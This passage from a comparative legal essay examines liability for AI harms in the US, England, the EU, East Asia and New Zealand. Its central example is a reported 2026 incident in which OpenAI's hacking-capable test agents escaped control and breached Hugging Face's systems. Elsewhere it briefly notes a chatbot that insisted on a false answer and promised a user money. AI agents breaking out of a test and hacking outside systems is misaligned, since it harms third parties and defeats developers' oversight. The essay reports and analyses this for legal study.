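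Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both strict product liability and negligence in how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and in its failure to warn users. The negligence claims can continue even if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Lines also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and asked for a jury.

OpenAI has sometimes argued that courts should stay out altogether. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff's article in Scientific American, reports that the company asked the court to dismiss his case, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. This argument is stronger against someone who wants a court to control AI development than against a bereaved family seeking compensation, since judges routinely decide injury claims.

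### When the state is the claimant

State governments have started asking courts for changes that closely resemble preventive regulation. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, 2026). It has since asked for an injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Dickinson Wright. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need outside approval for its safeguards even though no legislature had passed a licensing law.

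California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on November 16. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. The state can bring these claims without finding a victim willing to sue.

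Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI has told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The injunction and the claim on OpenAI's profits therefore threaten the company much more than the fines do.

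Public nuisance is the most promising of these claims for collective risk, because it deals with danger to the public as well as individual losses. California won such a claim in 2017, when a state appeal court upheld an order for three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already in people's homes. California now has to show that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighs the testing's social value, and a judge may hesitate to find this when most of the harm has not happened.

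The investigation has already produced information. OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena in October, which private claimants have no power to do. This is some evidence that legal pressure can overcome a company's reluctance to disclose, though it is unclear from the number alone how serious the other incidents were.

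The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue but a poor defence, since a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. No court had ruled on the allegations when California filed them.

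### Contracts that move the cost to customers

In the July breach, OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so there was no customer to share the blame. When a business runs an agent it bought, the victim can usually sue the business. As Dickinson Wright explains, American agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it, so the business can't claim that the agent acted on its own.

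The business may then have to bear the loss under its contract with the AI provider. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose new terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for an agent that breaks into a supplier's systems and does $3 million of damage. If the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees, the retailer has to pay the other $2.94 million, even if the main cause was a fault in the model that only the provider could have fixed.

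The supplier never agreed to that contract, so it can sue the provider. But it has to prove, without much access to the model, that the provider was careless, while the retailer is easy to identify. Many victims will sue the retailer instead, so the provider, which is best placed to prevent the next accident, may pay very little.

### The AI LEAD Act

Two bills in the US Senate would change these rules. One is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would settle the argument over whether software is a product by declaring every AI system to be one. A claimant could win by proving careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

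The bill is less strict than it first appears because many design claims would still require proof that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A developer could use its compliance with official safety rules as evidence, but could still lose.

The bill would also make it harder for developers to shift liability to others. A developer could not use its contracts to limit its liability unreasonably. A customer would normally be liable only if it had substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. However, if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the customer would be liable in its place. That would protect victims but be hard on a small firm whose supplier had gone bankrupt.

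The bill would help Hugging Face in one respect, because it counts financial injury as harm. But it is poorly suited to internal tests. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds AI for its own use, yet its rules on defects refer to the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI never distributed the research model. The bill also lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue but doesn't mention companies, although elsewhere it refers to harm to businesses. Congress would need to clarify this if it wants businesses to be able to sue over escaped agents.

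### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill aimed directly at such agents. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who build or run agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be liable | Developers, and some customers | Developers and operators of AI agents |
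| What a developer must have done | Failed to take reasonable care, broken a promise about the product or sold a defective one | Failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| What an operator must have done | Substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it, unless it is standing in for the developer | Knowingly run an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking |
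| Consequences | Compensation and injunctions, with civil penalties in cases brought by the US attorney general | Criminal and civil liability, and injunctions |

The new bill would remove the main obstacle to a hacking claim over the July breach. OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing their ability to do so. A court would only have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the company had left its monitoring tools off.

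The same wording makes the bill's criminal provisions harder to defend. A developer that had "reason to know" of a danger may only have been careless, yet Murphy says executives could go to prison. The federal hacking law already allows sentences of up to ten years for some first offences, and Hawley wants heavier penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The rule for operators is also unclear, because recklessness is a state of mind, which an AI agent doesn't have in the legal sense, so courts would probably have to look at what the operator knew.

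Other bills would help victims less directly. One would have a federal agency write standards for identifying AI agents on a network, although the standards would be voluntary for most organisations (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They might help a victim find out whom to sue, but an agent that has escaped from a test may not identify itself.

Neither liability bill appears close to becoming law. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that a Senate hearing on September 30 ended without agreement on what to do next. President Trump has repeatedly opposed more regulation of AI. On November 9, Dickinson Wright wrote that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce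 it.

### The same breach in England

If the agents had instead broken into a company in London, and it sued under English law, its best precedent might be *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970). Young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night while the officers guarding them slept, and they damaged a yacht. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. A developer that lets agents escape from a test is in a similar position, but the yacht was an obvious target close to the offenders' camp, while an agent on the internet could attack almost anyone.

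English courts restrict claims for financial loss much as American ones do. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 profit it could have made on other metal while the power was off. The London company could therefore recover the cost of rebuilding its servers more easily if the court accepted that the agents had physically damaged them.

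Statutes would give it little help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it excludes damage to business property and may not cover software supplied on its own. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime only if the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Unlike the American laws, it gives victims no separate right to claim compensation.

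### What remains of Rylands v. Fletcher

England once had a rule that seemed to fit escaped AI agents. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself, because someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land must pay for the damage if it escapes. American strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities grew partly out of this case.

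English judges have since made the rule much narrower:

- In 1946 the House of Lords refused to apply it to an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the site.
- In 1993 it added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage.
- In 2003 it limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous things and unusual uses of land, and confirmed that people cannot use it to claim for personal injuries.

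Running hundreds of agents trained to hack might count as exceptionally dangerous and unusual, and the agents did escape in the ordinary sense. But the rule now protects only interests in land. A company that keeps its data on rented servers would have to persuade a court to extend a rule that judges have been narrowing for more than a century.

### Costs and damages in England

In England, a judge nearly always decides the case without a jury. The claimant also takes a bigger financial risk, because the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. In the earlier example, the victim had a 40% chance of recovering $2 million, and each side's lawyers cost $600,000. If the loser paid all the costs, the victim would gain only $80,000 on average and have a 60% chance of losing $1.2 million. English lawyers can also work for a share of the winnings, but a business that lost would normally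 still have to pay the other side's costs unless it had insurance against them.

In England, punitive (or "exemplary") damages would rarely make up for this. Since *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), courts have awarded them only for oppressive conduct by public officials, for wrongs the defendant expected to profit from even after paying compensation, or where a statute allows them. A developer might owe them if it decided that paying victims was cheaper than testing its models, but not if it was merely reckless.

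These rules spare English companies many weak claims, but they also mean fewer people investigate what a developer did. English litigation is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator, which gives reformers more reason to build other systems.

### Law reform and self-driving cars

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* in July 2025. It warned that an AI system may cause harm for which no person is liable, and raised the possibility of giving some systems legal personality but did not recommend it. The commission has also begun reviewing product liability, including how the 1987 Act should treat software and AI, and planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. Better rules on software would help consumers but would do little for a company like Hugging Face unless the law also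 covered business losses.

Britain has gone much further with self-driving vehicles, following an earlier report by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The vehicle must be able to drive legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company must also take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and can face penalties if it hides safety information. The government expects to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

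A 2018 law, which the 2024 Act builds on, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim regardless of who was at fault. It can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. Blame still matters, but the companies argue about it between themselves after the victim has been paid.

The 2024 Act separately provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. Engineers therefore have less reason to be defensive with them than with a claimant's lawyer, although the inspectors can also require people to provide information.

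A similar system for AI agents could have paid Hugging Face within weeks and sent inspectors to OpenAI with the power to examine the warnings from May. But copying the rules for cars would not be enough. The 2018 law covers injuries and damaged property and caps property claims, so some of Hugging Face's expenses might go unpaid. Insurers also have far less experience with agents that hack than with car accidents. The scheme would work best for common accidents involving agents already in use, and a legislature would have to extend it to cover unreleased models in internal tests.

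## Liability for AI in continental Europe, East Asia and New Zealand

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hosting company in Berlin, a German court would normally apply German law, because European rules usually subject tort claims to the law of the country where the damage occurred. Germany and France have civil law systems, in which judges start from a written code instead of earlier cases. Both codes generally require fault for liability, but both countries have long imposed strict liability for some kinds of harm.

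### Germany's fault rule and its list of dangers

Section 823 of the German Civil Code makes people pay if they intentionally or carelessly injure someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right". Purely financial loss is not on the list, so the Berlin company would first have to show that the agents damaged something it owned. A German appeal court made this easier in 1995 by treating the loss of data on a hard disk as damage to the disk. Wagner (2026) told the German parliament in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that lawyers still argue about whether data themselves are a protected right. The company could probably recover the cost of rebuilding altered servers, but whether it could recover the cost of checking untouched ones is less certain.

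The claimant would also have to prove carelessness. Germany's Federal Court of Justice shifted this burden to manufacturers in 1968, in a case about a farmer whose chickens died from a contaminated vaccine. It reasoned that only the manufacturer knew how the vaccine had been made. The same reasoning fits a developer that holds all the test records, but the vaccine maker had sold its product, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover an internal test.

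A victim can also rely on a criminal statute meant to protect it, such as the German laws against hacking. These laws require intent, but in German law someone acts intentionally if they see that harm is possible and accept it. That is probably easier to prove than the knowledge Californian law requires. The victim would still need evidence that somebody at OpenAI thought the agents might break in and went ahead anyway.

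Alongside the fault rule, other provisions impose strict liability for particular dangers. A pet's keeper pays for the harm it does, and a car's keeper pays for accidents even if the driver was careful. Other statutes cover aircraft, nuclear plants and certain polluting factories. Many of these rules cap damages. A car keeper's strict liability for property damage is normally limited to €1 million, although a careless driver's liability has no such limit.

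AI is not on the statutory list of activities subject to strict liability, and German courts refuse to add to that list. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice declined to apply strict liability to a burst water main because the statute did not mention water pipes, which the legislature later added. German judges therefore can't classify AI as abnormally dangerous on their own authority, as Weil asks American judges to do. Developers in Germany know in advance which rule applies, but people harmed by a new technology can't rely on strict liability until the legislature extends it to that technology.

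### France's liability for things in one's keeping

French judges have been much bolder. The French Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their keeping. For most of the 19th century, courts treated this clause as only an introduction to the specific rules that follow it. In 1896 France's highest civil court used it to impose liability for a tugboat boiler explosion that killed a mechanic. In 1930, in a case about a girl hit by a lorry, the court confirmed that keepers can't escape liability by proving they were careful. They have to show that something outside their control, which they could neither foresee nor prevent, caused the harm.

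The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In 1941 the court held that a doctor was not liable for a death caused by a thief driving his stolen car, because he was no longer its keeper. OpenAI might argue that it had similarly lost control of its agents, but nobody else had taken control of them. The code's rule on animals also weighs against this argument, because an owner has to pay even if the animal has strayed or escaped.

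French lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing" at all, and a reform draft that the justice ministry published in 2017 would have limited the rule to physical objects. If software counts, a hosting company in Paris could win without proving fault. It could also recover more than the Berlin company, because French law has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss that is certain and direct. If software does not count, the company can still sue under the code's ordinary fault rule.

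### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union has added common strict liability rules to these national ones. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. This settles a question that American courts are still debating. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

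Suppose a household robot controlled by an AI model pours boiling water over its owner. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the robot was defective and burns are typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the burns.

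Even with the developer's records, a claimant may still face excessive difficulty proving her case because nobody can explain how the model reached its decision. She then only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence, but it does not require the claimant to connect the malfunction with anyone's carelessness.

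Under the directive, a developer still escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence seems to cover the unpredictable behaviour for which Weil most wants strict liability. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile this with the defence. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which the equivalent defence succeeded, so developers would be unwise to rely on it.

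For a break-in at a hosting company, the directive offers almost nothing, for three reasons:

- **The victim is a company.** Only natural persons have a right to compensation. A company can sue only if it has taken over a person's claim, as a health insurer might after paying for treatment.
- **The losses are professional.** The directive excludes property used only for work, and data used for work at all. A photographer could claim for a ruined laptop that she also uses at home, but not for her clients' pictures on it. Purely financial loss does not count either.
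- **The model was still under test.** A developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

OpenAI could rely on the last exemption for an unreleased model that it tested in California. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if a developer ran such a test in a data centre in Paris. The definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make products for their own use, and the text does not specify whether a test counts as a first use. Even if a test did count, the other two exclusions would still defeat the hosting company's claim.

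Wagner finds the exclusion of business property absurd. If a defective product causes a crash, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive for damage to the vehicle, but the owner of a delivery van can't. National legislatures probably can't correct this, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down a French attempt to do so under the old directive. But Wagner supports excluding business data, because otherwise a software maker whose product let in malware could owe enormous sums to every affected business. Excluding business data would help keep software makers solvent, but it also removes strict liability for some of the largest losses that hacking agents could cause.

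### Putting the directive into national law

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to change their laws. Germany published its act in the official gazette on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Spain was still at an early stage at the end of October. A claimant in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a company under the directive itself, because EU directives bind governments and a claim against a private party must rest on national law.

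The old rules still cover products already on the market, so both regimes will apply for about ten years. AI models may come under the new rules sooner, because a model substantially modified by an update or continued learning counts as a new product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the new regime abolishes the old caps on liability and the €500 threshold for property claims.

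Germany's parliament adopted broader rules on evidence than the directive requires. German courts will be able to order suppliers and market surveillance authorities to disclose documents, even if they are not parties to the case. An independent expert can examine secret material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees any of it. Wagner had doubted that EU law allowed disclosure orders against third parties, so a developer may challenge such orders.

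These powers apply only to product liability claims. The Berlin company would be suing for carelessness under section 823, so it would not benefit from them, although it needs the developer's records just as much. Wagner wants the same right to evidence in every civil case. This would help victims of an internal test more than any further change to the definition of a product.

The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, but Wagner warns that some representatives may have little money. The German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for authorised representatives and a privately financed compensation fund. At a hearing reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the federation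 of consumer organisations suggested copying Germany's fund for customers of insolvent travel companies.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law for cases the product rules leave out. Its AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made one part of it easier to prove. A claimant would have had to establish three things:

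1. The defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
3. The system's behaviour caused the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the behaviour, unless the defendant proved otherwise. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found this link excessively difficult to prove.

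The Berlin company could have used this rule, because it protected businesses as well as individuals and did not depend on a sale. If the company had proved that OpenAI was careless to leave its monitoring off, the court could have presumed that this was why the agents kept going. OpenAI would then have had to show that the monitoring available in early July would have missed them. But the company would still have had to prove the carelessness, and the proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. The proposal also would not have changed which losses German law compensates.

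The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement, and said it would consider whether to try another approach. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules already dealt with the problem. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to abandon the proposal. The wider right to evidence he proposes would be simpler than a special rule for AI, but it would not include a presumption of causation.

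Italy has since adopted similar rules on its own. A decree in force since September 30, 2026, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. If other countries write their own versions, European developers will face the differing rules that the EU proposal was meant to prevent.

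The break-ins by AI agents during testing revived the debate in Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak among the members of the European Parliament who say the incidents exposed gaps in the law (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). They worry that individuals and businesses are not fully protected when large companies run experiments. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, replied at a summit in October that the AI Act was enough.

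*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 26 the parties that normally support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a fair point about products on sale, but the revised directive already covers them. The stronger argument for a new law is that the directive does not cover businesses or unreleased models.

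### How the AI Act can help claimants

Virkkunen's answer is partly right, because preventive rules can also help people win compensation. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption that the product was defective. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. A developer that failed to install logging might therefore lose because the evidence is missing, when it might have won under an ordinary burden of proof.

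German claimants may be able to rely on the AI Act, as they can on the hacking laws, but courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties are meant to protect claimants. A duty to keep a medical system accurate plainly protects patients, but a duty to give officials technical documents may exist mainly to help the officials.

The help will be slow to arrive because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission has been able to enforce the separate duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Jahangir's interview with Uuk cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have received requests for information. The companies' answers could reveal weak safety practices, but a private claimant has no automatic right to see them.

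The AI Act also exempts most research and testing before a model's release. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI intended its July test to stay in a closed environment. The EU's scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies use internally. Without such oversight, a European victim of a test that escapes its closed environment may be unable to show that the developer broke any duty under the act.

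### Responsibility for what an AI system says

Product liability has another gap, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a mistaken health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product, and Wagner thinks the same applies to a chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice. A claimant might avoid the problem by challenging the chatbot's design, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, but European courts have not yet settled how to distinguish design from information.

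Ordinary civil law can fill part of this gap. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google can treat ordinary search results as somebody else's words, but it could not treat the summaries that way.

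Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it stands. He estimates that it produces 16,000 false summaries every second, based on a 10% error rate found in tests and more than five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, and most mistakes harm nobody. But the court's reasoning should make it harder for a developer to disown what its system does. The Berlin company would still have to prove carelessness, because attributing the agents' conduct to OpenAI does not establish fault.

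### China

A Chinese court was more lenient in a dispute over false AI output. A user asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. He sued the developer for a much smaller sum. In a ruling made public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a contract on its own.

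The Hangzhou court also treated the chatbot as a service instead of a product, so the user had to prove fault. He lost because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. The German and Chinese rulings both keep responsibility with the company, but the Hangzhou court looked closely at how careful the company had been. The difference may partly reflect the harm involved, since a false statement about a business can damage it before anybody checks.

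China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, combines three kinds of liability. A person who carelessly harms another's rights or interests must pay compensation. Makers of defective products are liable even if they were not at fault, and so are people who carry on "highly dangerous" activities. The code lists examples of such activities, including nuclear power, aircraft and explosives, and also has a general clause. Scholars disagree about whether judges can apply that clause to dangers the legislature did not mention.

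If the break-in had happened between two companies in Hangzhou, the fault rule would be the safest basis for a claim. A product liability claim would fail, because a Chinese producer has a defence if it never put the product into circulation. The general clause on dangerous activities might cover agents trained to hack, but only if a court agreed to extend it. Punitive damages would be unavailable, because the code allows them in product cases only when a known defect causes death or serious injury.

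China relies more on controlling AI before release. Since 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard for these checks lists 31 risks, many of which concern unlawful or discriminatory content. Officials can therefore stop a chatbot before it injures anyone, which no liability rule can do. But the rules exclude models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered a test like OpenAI's.

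### Japan and South Korea

Fault is also the default basis for liability in Japan and South Korea. Japan's Civil Code protects legal rights and other "legally protected interests", so a hosting company in Tokyo has a reasonable chance of recovering its costs if it can prove carelessness. Unlike the European directive, Japan's product liability law covers damage to business property. But it counts only physical goods as products, so it applies to a robot with faulty software but not to software supplied on its own.

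Under Japanese law, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault and without any upper limit. It must also arrange insurance or other security, normally ¥120 billion (under $1 billion) per site. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the plant's owner, TEPCO, owed far more than that and could not have paid without help. The government created a body to finance the compensation, which has passed ¥10 trillion. Even though TEPCO's liability was strict and unlimited, victims depended on public money to get paid promptly.

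Japan's 2025 law on AI mainly promotes the technology. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but sets no fines. A claimant could cite the government's guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though a binding rule would be stronger evidence.

South Korea strengthened its product liability law after a humidifier disinfectant killed many people. Since 2018, courts have presumed defect and causation once a victim proves that the injury happened during normal use, that its cause was under the manufacturer's control, and that such injuries do not normally happen without a defect. A manufacturer that knew of a defect and did nothing can owe up to three times the damage if somebody dies or suffers serious harm. As in Japan, these rules cover physical products, so the hosting company would have to prove negligence.

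Under another Korean law, users could sue the hosting company if the agents took their personal data, and the company would have to prove that it had protected the data carefully. Companies that hold a large amount of personal data must carry insurance or set money aside for such claims. Victims can therefore sue a local company, but that company, which was itself attacked, has to pay first and then recover the money from the developer.

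South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to assess and reduce risks and to set up a system for managing safety incidents. A court could use these requirements as a standard for judging carelessness. But the largest fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. For a frontier developer, a possible civil claim is a bigger financial threat than the fine.

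### New Zealand's alternative to lawsuits

New Zealand went much further than any of these countries by removing most lawsuits over personal injury. Since 1974 a public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), has paid for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings after an accident, whoever was at fault. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners, together with taxes, fund the scheme. In return, injured people can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers. They can still seek exemplary damages, but since 2010 only from defendants who intended the harm or consciously ran the risk.

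If lawsuits were essential for safety, New Zealand should have become noticeably more dangerous. The evidence is mixed:

- **Roads:** Craig Brown, a legal scholar, found in 1985 that driving had not become less safe after the change. Ian McEwin, an economist, estimated in 1989 that road deaths rose by about 16% in the parts of Australasia that had replaced lawsuits with no-fault schemes.
- **Hospitals:** A study published in 2002 found that 12.9% of admissions to New Zealand's public hospitals involved harm from treatment. Comparable studies found 10.8% in Britain and 16.6% in Australia, where patients can sue.
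- **Workplaces:** An official taskforce concluded in 2013 that New Zealand's record was worse than those of Australia and Britain.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of lawsuits. The oil crisis and lower speed limits changed driving in the 1970s, the hospital studies did not define harm in exactly the same way, and New Zealand has many workers in dangerous industries such as forestry. Australia also compensates many workplace injuries regardless of fault. The hospital figures suggest that abolishing lawsuits did not cause a disaster, but they can't rule out a moderate loss of safety.

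The Pike River mine explosion, which killed 29 men in 2010, shows that a country that gives up lawsuits needs adequate safety inspections. A royal commission found serious failures by both the mining company and the government, which had employed only two mines inspectors nationwide. A court ordered the company to pay the families NZ$3.4 million, but it was insolvent and at first offered only NZ$5,000 for each man. ACC's support did not depend on the company's solvency, but it could not make up for the lack of inspections.

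For AI, the scheme's main advantage is speed. Somebody injured by a robot would receive treatment and income without having to explain how its model worked or find out which company made it. But a foreign developer does not owe ACC levies merely because New Zealanders use its models, so local employers and taxpayers might bear most of the cost. A special levy on developers, like the risk-based fees that Trout proposes, could correct this.

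The scheme also covers mental injury only in certain circumstances, such as when it follows a physical injury. A chatbot user whose delusions worsened might have no cover and would then have to prove negligence, as in the United States. The scheme does not cover property or data, so a hosting company in Auckland would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim under rules that New Zealand inherited from England, and would probably face similar arguments over purely financial loss.

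### Eight answers to the same break-in

The table assumes that the developer and the hosting company are in the same country, that the developer was testing an unreleased model, and that nobody intended the attack. Germany and France also have the EU product rules, which would not help this victim. England may extend product liability to software. On October 8, the Law Commission opened a consultation on this, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and its final report is due in late 2027.

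| System | Main trigger of liability | Burden of proof | Punitive damages | Compulsory insurance (none specifically for frontier developers) | Preventive duties for AI | Likely result for the hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Fault; strict for listed dangers | Claimant, with exceptions for manufacturers | No | Cars, aircraft, nuclear plants | EU AI Act, with most testing exempt | Recovers for altered servers if it proves carelessness |
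| France | Fault, or harm by a thing in one's keeping | Keeper must prove an outside cause | No | Cars, nuclear plants | EU AI Act, with most testing exempt | May win without fault if software is a "thing" |
| China | Fault; strict for defective products and highly dangerous activities | Claimant in fault cases | Limited by statute | Cars | Assessment before many public releases | Good claim if it proves carelessness |
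| Japan | Fault; strict for defective goods and nuclear plants | Claimant in most cases | No | Cars, nuclear plants | Guidance without fines | Good claim if it proves carelessness |
| South Korea | Fault; strict for defective goods | Claimant, with presumptions for goods | Limited by statute | Cars, large holders of personal data | Risk management for the largest models | Good claim if it proves carelessness |
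| New Zealand | No-fault cover for injuries; fault for property | Claimant in property cases | Rare | ACC levies for injuries | No general licensing of AI | Ordinary negligence claim outside the scheme |
| United States (California) | Fault; strict for defective products and abnormal dangers | Claimant | Yes, for malice, oppression or fraud | Cars, large reactors | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Uncertain claim, but strong pressure to settle |
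| England | Fault; strict for some products and land uses | Claimant | Rare | Cars, nuclear plants | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles | Uncertain claim, with a high risk of paying costs |

The rules in the punitive damages column can also affect whether a country's courts enforce foreign awards. Courts in Germany (1992), Japan (1997) and France (2010) have refused to enforce punitive awards made by California courts. The French court objected to the size of the award, not to punitive damages as such. Weil's scheme would therefore be hard to use against a developer whose assets were in one of these countries.

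The need to prove fault is a serious obstacle to claims over an ordinary break-in. French law shows that a country can remove this obstacle without a new statute if its courts are willing to treat software as a thing. The European presumptions are a milder remedy for people injured by products.

Other obstacles would remain under strict liability. The European directive is strict, but it does not cover companies' losses, damage to business data or harm from models that have not reached the market. Legislatures could change these limits, for example by making developers liable for harm from models they use as well as models they sell. Preventive rules in Europe and China would need a similar change to cover internal tests.

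The largest risks raise further problems. Tran finds both fault and strict liability inadequate when nobody can trace a harm to its cause, and neither rule helps when the liable party is bankrupt or the harm has no identifiable victim. These limits come from relying on liability at all. New Zealand avoids some of them by paying injured people from a common fund, but a fund does not stop a dangerous test unless somebody inspects the test or charges the developer for the risk.
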